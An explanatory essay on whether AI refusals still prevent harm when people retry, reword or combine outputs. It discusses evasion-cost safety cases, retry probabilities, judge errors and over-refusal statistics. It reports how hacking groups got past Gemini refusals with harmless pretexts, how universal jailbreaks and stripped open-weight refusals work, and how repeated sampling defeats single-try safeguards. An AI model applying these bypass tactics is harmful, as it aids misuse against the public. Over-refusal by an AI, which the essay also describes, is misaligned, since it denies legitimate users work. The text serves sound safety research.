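# Do refusals reduce harm when a person retries, selects and edits AI outputs?

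## What a refusal can and cannot stop

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. People could use some of this help to cause harm, so the companies that offer the models train them to decline certain requests and add filters to catch others. A *refusal* is a response in which the model or a filter declines a request. It is one kind of *safeguard*, which is any measure against misuse.

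Testers usually score refusals one request at a time, by sending a model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it declines. But a person who means to do harm may ask again, rephrase the request, try a competitor's chatbot, or take a partial answer and work out the rest. The count alone can't show how much harm refusals still prevent when people do this.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

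Models learn to refuse in a late stage of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method. Developers give a model a request together with the company's written policy, and record its reasoning and its answer. They then train a new model to produce that answer from the request alone, so that it learns to reason about the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Under traditional refusal training, a good score meant complying with acceptable requests and refusing the others.

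The weakness of refusals is that the model has to infer a person's intent from their wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two differently worded requests for the same technical information. It fully answered the neutral version and flatly refused the one that sounded suspicious. OpenAI responded with *safe completion*, a training approach that limits what the answer contains instead of judging only whether to answer.

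A filter, or *classifier*, is a second model that checks the assistant's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical developer. An input classifier reads each request before the assistant does. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together, which helps when a harmful request looks innocent until it is answered. Both log what they block. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities.

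OpenAI and Google both run versions of this. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for businesses that build on GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Google says it counters abuse of Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling accounts.

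This all assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. But anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it privately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from such models. Whoever runs the copy can also switch off the filters, and the developer cannot fix that copy afterwards.

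### Refusing, answering in part, answering in full

Suppose a bakery instructs its website chatbot to keep its rye bread recipe secret, and a customer asks for it. The chatbot could refuse fully by saying it cannot share the recipe, or comply fully by giving the exact recipe. A *partial refusal* gives some of what the person asked for, usually general information, and withholds the rest. For example, the chatbot might explain that rye bread needs a sour starter, a wet dough and a slow bake, but leave out the weights, times and temperatures.

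*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the scale more finely, separating a bare refusal from one that gives a reason and one that points to a safer topic. Its 480 participants rated such responses. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. However, participants liked full compliance best, even when the study had assigned them a malicious motive, so their ratings indicate how pleasant a response is but not how safe.

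It is not obvious how a test should count the partial answer about rye bread. A scorer who looks for phrases like "I can't" will record compliance, while one who looks for the secret quantities will record a successful defence. But a customer who already bakes may have needed only the general outline.

### The person who keeps going

An *operator* is a person who uses a model for a harmful end. Operators can repeat or reword a request, or take it to another company's model or an open-weight one. They can save two good paragraphs from five poor answers and correct the mistakes from their own knowledge or by trial and error. An operator who wants to make the rye loaf could take the outline from the bakery's chatbot, look up usual proportions in a cookbook, and bake until the result tastes right, without ever getting the recipe in a single answer.

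People do retry after a refusal. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked hacking group that asked Gemini for help against a system it had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details. The group then repeated the request under a harmless pretext, got a useful answer, and kept using the pretext in later work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, lists rewording a request and breaking it into smaller steps as ways users still obtain harmful outputs.

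A refusal rate measured on single requests can mislead in both directions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 50 harmful requests on a model, repeating each one 100 times without changing a word. The model seldom complied on the first try, but over 100 tries every request drew at least one answer that contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Manual inspection found a real success for only about 42% of the requests, because many answers without a refusal were useless. Counting only first answers therefore missed most of what repeated requests can produce, while treating every answer without a refusal phrase as a success overstated it. Even so, if a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100 and each try is independent, a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

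Even a perfect count of the requests a model answers would not measure harm. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance in its own figures may not indicate risk, since it does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some requests also matter more than others. A model that refuses nine of an operator's ten questions has stopped very little if it answers the only one they could not have solved alone, whereas reliably refusing that one question might stop the whole project.

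Clymer and colleagues propose a different measurement. A *red team*, a group recruited to test a system's safeguards by attacking them, is timed as it works through a set of harmful requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as an unrestricted model would give). The result is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent, and the hours are the *evasion cost*. This is much closer to an operator's actual situation, though it still measures only the answers people obtain, not what they do with them.

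### Three quantities

How much harm refusals prevent depends on what the operator could do without the model, what the model would add if it never refused, and how much of that addition the refusals take away. Clymer and colleagues use the same parts to estimate risk. They start with the existing risk, compare it with the risk from a version of the model trained to answer everything, and then account for the safeguards.

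To illustrate why all three matter, suppose that of 100 operators attempting a harmful task, 20 would succeed without the model, 50 with a model that never refuses, and 40 with the model as sold. The unrestricted model adds 30 successes, and refusals prevent 10 of these, leaving 20. If 48 operators would succeed without the model instead of 20, even flawless refusals could prevent only two successes, because the other 48 operators don't need the model. The model might decline 95% of harmful test requests in either case.

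The *baseline* is what the operator could do without the model. *Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the best alternative, such as web search. Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a design in which one group gets the AI system and a baseline group has to rely on other resources. The UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write plans for a laboratory procedure in virology. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with a group that had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, not 94%. The figure also covers only writing a plan, which is very different from carrying one out.

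A trial with two groups allows only one comparison. Isolating the effect of refusals would require a third group that uses the same model with its safeguards switched on.

The meaning of "uplift" varies between organisations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that the term implies that AI improves people's performance, while some trials find that it does not.

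The baseline for comparison also changes over time. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and a recurring complaint was that AI tools are now so common in ordinary work that it is getting hard to define a group "without AI". The problem is greater for refusals. If a rival's model or a downloaded one will answer the same question, the operator's best alternative is already an AI system, and one company's refusals can remove only the advantage its model has over that alternative. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) used this comparison to test claims about misuse. It defined *marginal risk* as the danger a model adds to what existing technology already poses. It assessed that risk as low for one kind of misuse and considerable for another, so a result for one harm can't be assumed to hold for others.

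### What a refusal can do even if someone gets past it

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse, and a *universal* jailbreak works across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. But a refusal that experts can overcome may still turn some people away, slow the others down, and leave a record that somebody can act on.

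Some people stop after a refusal. Computer Weekly, reporting Google's findings from January 2025, describes a state-backed hacking group that asked Gemini for code to flood websites with traffic. Gemini declined, and the group abandoned the session. This is weak evidence that the refusal prevented harm, because Google could not see whether the group then tried a different chatbot. Refusals are probably more effective against amateurs, who are less likely to know what else to use.

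Refusals slow down people who keep trying. The UK institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that the later one took its experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the answers would save, a sensible person does without the model, and Clymer and colleagues modelled this trade-off. But someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it and share it until the developer patches it. Delay also has some value for everyone else, because it creates what the UK institute calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a capability exists and most malicious users cannot yet easily get at it.

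The record of attempts may matter most against operators who keep trying, since each attempt adds to it. After the hacking group changed its pretext, Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved and used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model. An Iranian group that had also met refusals and tried pretexts pasted in a script containing its control server's address and encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. But a record helps only if the company can connect the attempts and someone then acts. If an operator spreads the work over four companies, each has only part of the record, and if the operator uses a downloaded model, no company has any record.

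### The case against

*Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, December 2023) calls trained refusals "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. Such a person can pay someone to train the refusals out of an open model, and the open models available at the time were already good enough for scams or disinformation. The argument does not cover filters that run as separate models, which have since become a large part of the defence. It still fully applies to harms that an open-weight model can already support.

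A second objection is that refusals also block legitimate users. This *over-refusal* is common in computer security, where defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused about one in eight requests from participants in a sanctioned defence exercise. Scale Labs complains that most safety benchmarks count every refusal as a success, so over-refusal doesn't lower the score.

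Together, the two objections suggest that a refusal isn't worth its drawbacks if a single retry defeats it. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports a small natural experiment. During a test of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, OpenAI's screening flagged 43 trials as a possible cybersecurity risk. The agent software automatically reconnected and tried again, and 25 of the 43 trials ran to completion. The other 18 ended there, though they were benchmark tasks, not attacks. An attacker using the same software would have had the same automatic retry. This kind of block stops people who don't retry, whatever their intent. The operator retries by definition, while an honest user with a deadline may well give up.

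The trade-off between stopping misuse and blocking honest users depends on who gives up after a refusal. Narayanan and colleagues themselves hold that trained refusals work against casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who wants help with bullying, and that they strengthen other defences. Their follow-up, *AI safety is not a model property*, adds that models should refuse some content regardless of the user's intent, most clearly child sexual abuse material. The trade-off also improves if the company notices retries. But honest people retry too, and a log of repeated attempts does not show why someone made them. Google's analysts faced this problem with the prompts that had got past Gemini, which would have been harmless coming from a genuine contestant in a security competition.

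## A model that turns refusals into lost time

Whether a refusal prevents harm depends partly on how long the person is willing to keep trying. The 2025 paper by Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues expresses this as an equation. The paper is an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical company has to show that its AI assistant keeps the yearly risk from novices trying to produce a pathogen below a set threshold. The central idea is that safeguards slow these novices down, and some give up before they finish.

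### Measuring the time

The company starts with a set of harmful requests like those a real operator would make at each stage of the project. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, it can substitute milder ones that the safeguards refuse just as thoroughly. The staff who build the safeguards never see the set, because they might otherwise tune the safeguards to it.

A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may reword a request, split it up, consult other AI models or buy a jailbreak on the black market. They may also combine the useful parts of any number of answers into one submission, so the test covers much of the selecting a real operator would do. A tester moves on once the graders give a high enough score. Contractors earn a bonus for demonstrating more risk, and members of the public earn money only for requests they get answered.

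The testers have one advantage over an operator, because they can submit an answer every five minutes or so without penalty and learn each time how correct it was. An operator has no grader and might lose weeks to a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues considered penalising wrong submissions, which they thought more realistic, but decided against it because they preferred to overestimate what operators can do.

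The shape of the resulting evasion-cost curve depends on how widely a tester can reuse each bypass. If the tester needs a day to find a bypass that then works for everything, the curve jumps at the first answer and stays almost flat. If every answer needs a new bypass, the curve keeps climbing.

### From hours to risk

The rest of the calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
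| t | Time an operator has put into the project |
| T, with density f_T(t) | How long operators persist before they stop, which varies between them |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an assistant that has no safeguards |
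| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguards on |
| r | Number of requests answered so far |
| Q | Harmful requests an operator makes per day when nothing blocks them |
| E(r) | Evasion cost of getting r requests answered |
| R | Expected damage per year |
| U | Uplift, the part of that damage due to the assistant |

Experts on the threat estimate persistence, the number of attempts, the damage and p_none. They use tests of the assistant's abilities to estimate p_pre and Q, and the red team supplies E(r). That leaves p_post, which follows from the key relation:

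p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An operator whose assistant never refuses has r answers after r/Q days. With safeguards on, the same operator takes E(r) days longer to get r answers and then has the same chance of success. Safeguards therefore only delay success for an operator who never gives up. They prevent harm only when the delay makes an operator give up before succeeding.

The yearly risk with safeguards on is

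R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral takes each possible length of attempt, multiplies the chance of success by how common that length is, and adds up the results. Uplift is the difference in risk between having the guarded assistant and having none:

U = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's second equation, which defines R(none), appears to contain a misprint, with p_pre inside the integral where the definitions call for p_none. As printed, the uplift calculation would subtract the risk posed by an assistant with no safeguards. Since safeguards only cause delay, the uplift could then never rise above zero, and every assistant would look harmless. Replacing p_pre with p_none gives the quantity that the paper describes in words.

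### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A project needs 100 answers, and an operator can use 10 a day, so without safeguards it takes 10 eight-hour working days. The project succeeds only when the operator has all 100 answers. The time an operator will work before giving up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 working days. An operator who is still working is therefore equally likely to give up on any day, however many have passed, and the share of operators still working after t days is e^(−t/20).

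| Safeguards | Working days needed | Operators who last that long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 61% |
| One-time bypass that takes 1 day | 11 | 58% |
| 2 hours of evasion for every answer | 35 | 17% |

Suppose the project would take 60 days without the assistant, and 5% of operators would keep going that long. The assistant then raises the chance of success by 56 percentage points with no safeguards, 53 with the one-time delay and 12 with the recurring delay. At 10 attempts a year, that is about 5.6, 5.3 and 1.2 extra successes.

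The operator loses two hours on each of 100 answers, or 25 working days in total, whereas a one-time bypass takes one day. If the project needed only four answers, both would take one day. If it needed 1,000, the bypass would still take one day, but the recurring delays would total 250 days. Recurring delays therefore deter long projects far more than one-time delays do, and a test that records only whether anyone got through cannot distinguish between them.

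A universal jailbreak is valuable to an operator because it replaces repeated delays with a single one. Patching can make the delays recur. If the company in the example blocks each bypass after a day's use, and the operator needs another day to find the next one, the project takes 20 days and 37% last that long. Clymer and colleagues assume their hypothetical company patches every 24 hours. Account bans have a similar effect if the operator has to set up a new account each time.

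### How long operators persist

With exponential persistence, about 5% of the remaining operators give up with each extra day. A one-day delay therefore prevents about 5% of successes and a 25-day delay about 71%, however long the project would otherwise take. The effect depends on how long evasion takes relative to the operator's patience, so a day spent finding a jailbreak matters little to somebody who has set aside months.

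Real operators probably differ from each other more than the simple exponential implies. Suppose that nine in ten persist for 5 days on average and one in ten for 155, which keeps the overall mean at 20. About 22% would last the 10 days needed without safeguards, and 8% would last 35 days. Another 25 days of delay would lower that only to 7%, because almost all the operators still trying would be from the persistent group. Under the simple exponential, the same extra delay would lower the share from 17% to 5%.

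E(r) also depends on luck, so it is a random variable. One person may find a bypass in an hour, while another may never find one. If half of the operators in the example faced no evasion cost and half faced 50 days, the average would still be 25 days, but 33% would succeed instead of 17%. Putting an average into the equation can therefore make safeguards look more effective than they are. In this case, it would give a 71% reduction in successes, when the actual reduction would be about 46%.

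Controlled trials could supply better values for p_none and p_pre. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should focus on this kind of measurement. But a trial usually compares people after a fixed period, while the equation requires their chance of success at every point in the project. Trials with volunteers also don't show how long someone who wanted to cause harm would persist.

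### Where the assumptions strain

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, say that some are false, and argue that a company can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. Some of the assumptions are harder to make conservative than others.

The model assumes that operators make the same requests, in the same order, as they would if the assistant never refused. A real operator can skip a question that the assistant keeps refusing and look it up elsewhere. In the worked example, suppose that 80 of the 100 answers can be found with a search engine in an extra hour each, and the operator spends two hours evading refusals only for each of the other 20. The project then takes 25 days instead of 35, and 29% of operators last that long instead of 17%. The red team may take the requests in any order, such as easiest first, but this does not account for operators who get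 some answers elsewhere.

The equation also doesn't account for operators who abandon the assistant. If evasion took a full day per answer, the project would take 110 days and fewer than 1% of operators would finish, compared with 5% who would succeed with no assistant, so the calculated uplift would be negative. Some people might waste months this way, but most would notice the delay and go back to working without the assistant.

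The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which leaves out money, the quality of the answers and the chance of getting caught. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an earlier essay, proposes a defence that relies almost entirely on catching operators. Suppose monitoring catches a harmful request only 5% of the time. An operator who needs 100 requests then has a 99.4% chance of being caught before the last one, and the company bans them and informs the police. Even patient operators would have reason to fear this. However, the calculation treats every request as a fresh 5% risk, which is wrong if the operator has found a wording that reliably fools the monitor. Redwood Research proposes using several different monitoring models to make such a wording hard to find. Searching for one would also expose the operator,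 since each failed try gives the company another request to examine.

Both kinds of defence are weak when a harm needs few answers. Getting three answers at two hours each would take six hours, which would stop fewer than 4% of the operators in the worked example. Monitoring with a 5% chance of detection per request would catch about 14% of them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is difficult to justify for such harms. Redwood Research concedes that between one and 30 very good answers might be enough to help a bioterrorist, though it considers this unlikely. Large-scale cybercrime needs far more answers. The essay suggests that limiting criminals to about 100,000 requests might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, so a company could miss many requests and still stay under that figure.

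The equations use the same number of attempts, a, and the same damage from each, D, whether or not an assistant exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects that the equations combine or omit. AI can make an attack more likely to succeed, allow criminals to launch more attacks, or let them go after larger and better defended victims. Only the first fits naturally into p_pre. The second would raise a, and the third would raise D. Fixing a also leaves out a benefit of refusals, that they might discourage some people from starting.

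The last doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. Dependence alone would not change the expected damage, because expected values add whether or not events are connected. It would make bad years worse, since many attempts could succeed together. The bigger problem is that operators can share what they find. The first may spend 40 hours on a jailbreak that everyone else copies in minutes, so E(r) differs for later operators.

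### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues studied that possibility by simulating a universal jailbreak that makes every safeguard useless overnight. Attempts begin on random dates. An operator who is partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone whose assistant never refuses. In the published simulation, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the company's threshold. The company allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it acts in time.

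The three-month lag depends on the example values the researchers chose. It exists because even an unhindered project takes a long time, and there would be almost no lag for a harm that took only a few days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to try, which is optimistic if the jailbreak is public and easy to use. However, the printed pseudo-code seems to mistakenly double-count the progress an operator made before the jailbreak, which would make the risk climb too fast. If the published simulation ran on the same code, the corrected lag would be longer.

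Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They believe it is generally more helpful than no model, but advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to its details. They also warn that combining many pessimistic assumptions could cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

### What later work has kept

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced with several partners, aims to connect the results of safeguard tests to decisions about releasing a model. AISI presents this approach as only one option. A company could instead argue that its assistant isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that society has prepared for the harm.

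Later work has adopted the idea of measuring the effort a bypass takes more than it has adopted the model's equations. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) criticises tests that report only a success rate and ignore how much effort the attack took. It uses survival analysis, the statistics of how long something takes to happen, to measure how many strategies and turns of conversation an attacker needs before the first jailbreak. This is a clear improvement on a plain percentage, but it measures only the effort needed for the first success. An operator who needs 100 answers also has to know how much effort the other 99 will take.

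Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes grading jailbreaks by four criteria. *Discoverability*, how easily someone can obtain the technique, roughly matches the time an operator loses once. *Ease of weaponization* roughly matches the time lost repeatedly, because it covers the skill and retries needed to turn the technique into an attack, much of which an operator would have to repeat. A third criterion, *breadth*, is how many different tasks the same technique works on, and so how often the operator has to find a new one. In the draft scale that followed, Anthropic adds the scores. A sum is easier to apply to a newly reported jailbreak than an integral, but it leaves out the number of answers an attack needs and the attacker's patience.

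The fourth criterion is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and a score of zero on it makes the whole rating zero. In the case that prompted the proposal, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the bypass shows that evasion was possible, but p_pre was hardly higher than p_none for that task, so the safeguards had little uplift to remove.

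In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that several leading developers refer to safety cases, but that few companies use them so far and experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI. They also cite an analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the worry that asking researchers to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. It also quotes Clymer, who expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking.

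Motivated reasoning is a particular worry when a company estimates persistence, because outsiders would find the estimate hard to dispute. In the worked example, 17% of operators outlast the recurring delay if they persist for 20 days on average. The figure would be 3% if the company assumed 10 days, and 42% if it assumed 40.

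## Asking the same question again

An operator's simplest option after a refusal is to send the same request again. This takes no skill, and it can work because a language model may respond differently to the same request.

### Why a second try can go differently

A language model writes its response one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects everything that follows, so a response that begins differently may become an answer instead of a refusal.

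A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each fragment's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a single choice of fragment decides whether the model refuses or answers, and at temperature 1 it has a 98% chance of refusing and a 2% chance of answering. At temperature 0.5, the chance of an answer falls to about 0.04%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely fragment, so the model should always refuse.

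*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this randomness changes the outcome. Four open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew more than one label. More than half of these requests varied only between a refusal and a partial answer. Across the five responses at each temperature, the share of requests with more than one label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

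Some variation remains even at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes partly to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and partly to inconsistent labelling. Commercial models also vary at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, asked two Anthropic models harmless questions ten times each. Repeated responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

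### The arithmetic of retrying

If every try has the same chance p of getting an answer, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

(1 − p)^k is the chance that every try fails. With p = 2% and k = 50, it is about 36%, so the operator has about a 64% chance of getting an answer. Each answer takes 1/p tries on average, or 50 here. An operator who needs 100 answers would have to send about 5,000 requests, because the retrying starts over for each answer. The formula assumes that each try starts a new conversation, since an earlier refusal in the same conversation becomes part of the model's input and could change p.

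The formula can badly mislead if p is an average over many requests. The table compares two models that each answer 2% of harmful requests on the first try.

| Tries per request | Answered at least once, if every request has p = 2% | Answered at least once, if half have p = 4% and half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

Making each request only once cannot distinguish these models. But if half the requests never succeed, retrying can get at most 50% of all requests answered. In the extreme case, a model always answers one request in 50 and never answers the other 49, so its average is also 2% but retrying gains nothing. For any given average, retrying gets the most answers when every request has the same chance of success, so putting an average into the formula tends to overstate what retrying achieves.

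In practice, the chance of a safety failure seems to vary widely between requests. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 risky requests to GPT-4o and three open-weight models, three times each. About 14% of the responses failed the safety check. If every request had carried that same risk, about 63% of the request–model pairs would have had no failures in three tries, but 82% had none. More sampling produced further failures, and for most requests the measured failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 tries. Broadwater also counted incoherent responses as failures, so not every failure was dangerous.

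In Larsen's data, only about 13% of the request–model pairs produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. For those pairs, the median expected number of tries needed was two. More tries might also succeed with some of the other 87%, since 20 tries would usually miss a request that succeeds once in 500.

Temperature can change how success rates vary across requests without changing the average. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times at each of many settings. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests answered at least once rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, and over 49 tries those small chances produced successes.

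Earlier attack papers found that success rises with repeated attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the rate of increase depends on how the chance of success varies across requests, so a ranking based on one attempt can reverse after many.

### One hundred tries at 50 requests

The repeated requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, are a direct test of retrying. The study covered three small open-weight models, but only Llama 2-7B took part in this experiment, at temperature 0.8, the default of the software that ran it. In the study's main benchmark, where the model had one try at each request, none of the 50 succeeded by any of three automatic measures. After 100 tries the results depended heavily on who was judging:

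| How the researchers judged success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A larger model, Qwen3-30B, grading whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was | 50% |
| An informal check by hand | about 42% |

Some responses that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the request. The researchers ran the experiment only once, and the hand check relied on one author's subjective judgement. But that author largely agreed with Qwen3-30B on the cases it had marked as successes, so retrying probably got real answers to a large minority of the requests.

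It is harder to say what 1,000 tries would do. We would expect a result of 42% if every request had about a 0.5% chance of success per try, and nearly all of them would then succeed within 1,000 tries. We would also expect 42% if 21 requests had a higher chance and the model never answered the other 29, but then the figure would stay there. Plotting successes against the number of tries, as the study recommends, would help distinguish these possibilities.

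### Judging errors multiply too

The retry formula applies to a judge's mistakes as well as to a model's. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent. After 50 tries per request, it would report success on about 39.5% of requests even if the model had never helped. With 100 tries, an error rate of 0.7% would produce a reported success rate of about 50%.

Actual judges can do much worse than this on difficult responses. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label them. Four other automatic judges were only slightly better than chance at identifying the ones people considered harmful. The test was unusually hard because it excluded every response the first judge had labeled safe, including most plain refusals. But a retry experiment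 depends on these hard cases, since one flagged response is enough to count a request as answered. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Monteuuis and colleagues studied the judge's randomness, using four kinds of jailbreak on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers usually count a jailbreak as successful after one harmful verdict. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, in one case from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, so the judge's randomness had caused it. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated and that readers can't compare them across papers. Some of their results are imprecise because one evaluation set had only ten requests.

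Comparisons of jailbreak methods can mislead if one method gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published comparison gave a method 392 attempts at each request and its rival only one. Comparisons of models can also mislead if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. In a hypothetical example, two models each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%.

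A published rate may overstate what a jailbreak achieves in one try and still understate what someone could get in 1,000 tries. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row makes sense for a reproducible measurement, but an operator needs only one good answer.

### From small models to commercial ones

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small or old. The retry formula applies to any system whose responses vary, but the values of p do not carry over. Commercial products use newer models and often put filters around them. Monteuuis and colleagues call it an open question whether their results hold for such products. They did not try jailbreaks on commercial products because that would probably have broken the companies' terms of service. Schwinn and colleagues also excluded commercial models, partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

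The best direct evidence on recent products concerns a different kind of request, questions about suicide. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 fixed questions 100 times each in March 2026. They tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, both in the public apps and through the interfaces that software developers use. For questions clinicians had rated very high risk, 4.6% of responses in the apps were direct answers, compared with 24.8% through the developer interfaces. The same model can therefore give direct answers much more often when it lacks the app's extra protections.

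These are averages too, so they don't show how much a retry would help. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested the same questions on three earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 directly answered 13.67% of the very-high-risk questions on average, but nearly all of those answers were to one question, which it answered 81% of the time. It directly answered the other five about once in 500 tries overall. GPT-5 gave no direct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave about one in 600 tries. Most of the researchers work for a company that makes a rival chatbot, but that would not give them a reason to exaggerate how consistently OpenAI's models refuse.

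Commercial models can evidently refuse some questions almost every time, but that doesn't show how they would respond to repeated requests for help with an attack. Some of the 30 questions about suicide are requests for statistics or support, so a direct answer isn't always harmful.

### The curator's limit

Collecting many responses and keeping the best helps an operator only if they can tell which responses are good. Refusals are easy to discard, but a wrong answer may look as convincing as a correct one.

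Suppose each try has a 2% chance of a correct answer, a 6% chance of a plausible but wrong one and a 92% chance of a refusal. An expert who can spot the correct answer has a 64% chance of finding one in 50 tries and is almost certain to find one in 500. A novice who has to pick at random from the answers has about a 25% chance of picking a correct one, whether after 50 tries or 500, because wrong answers accumulate three times as fast as correct ones.

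The limit matters less when answers are quick to check. An operator can run software to see whether it works, but if checking takes weeks in a laboratory, every wrong answer wastes those weeks. Asking another AI model to sort the answers might help, but the judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested could barely do an easier task. They only had to recognise whether a model had complied, and the human labels they were compared with counted a willing answer as harmful even if it was factually wrong. Benchmarks also can't show how well a human novice would check the answers, which takes trials with human participants.

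### Making retries cost more

More consistent refusals would reduce p. Cutting it from 2% to 0.2% lowers the chance of success in 50 tries from 64% to about 10%, and raises the average number of tries needed from 50 to 500. This helps a lot against someone typing by hand, but much less against an automated script. Running the model at temperature 0 would eliminate most rare answers, but a request that the model usually answers would then succeed almost every time.

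Rate limits restrict k instead. If an account could send only ten harmful requests a day, the 5,000 tries needed for 100 answers would take 500 days. A limit on all requests would have to be far looser, because legitimate businesses send many thousands.

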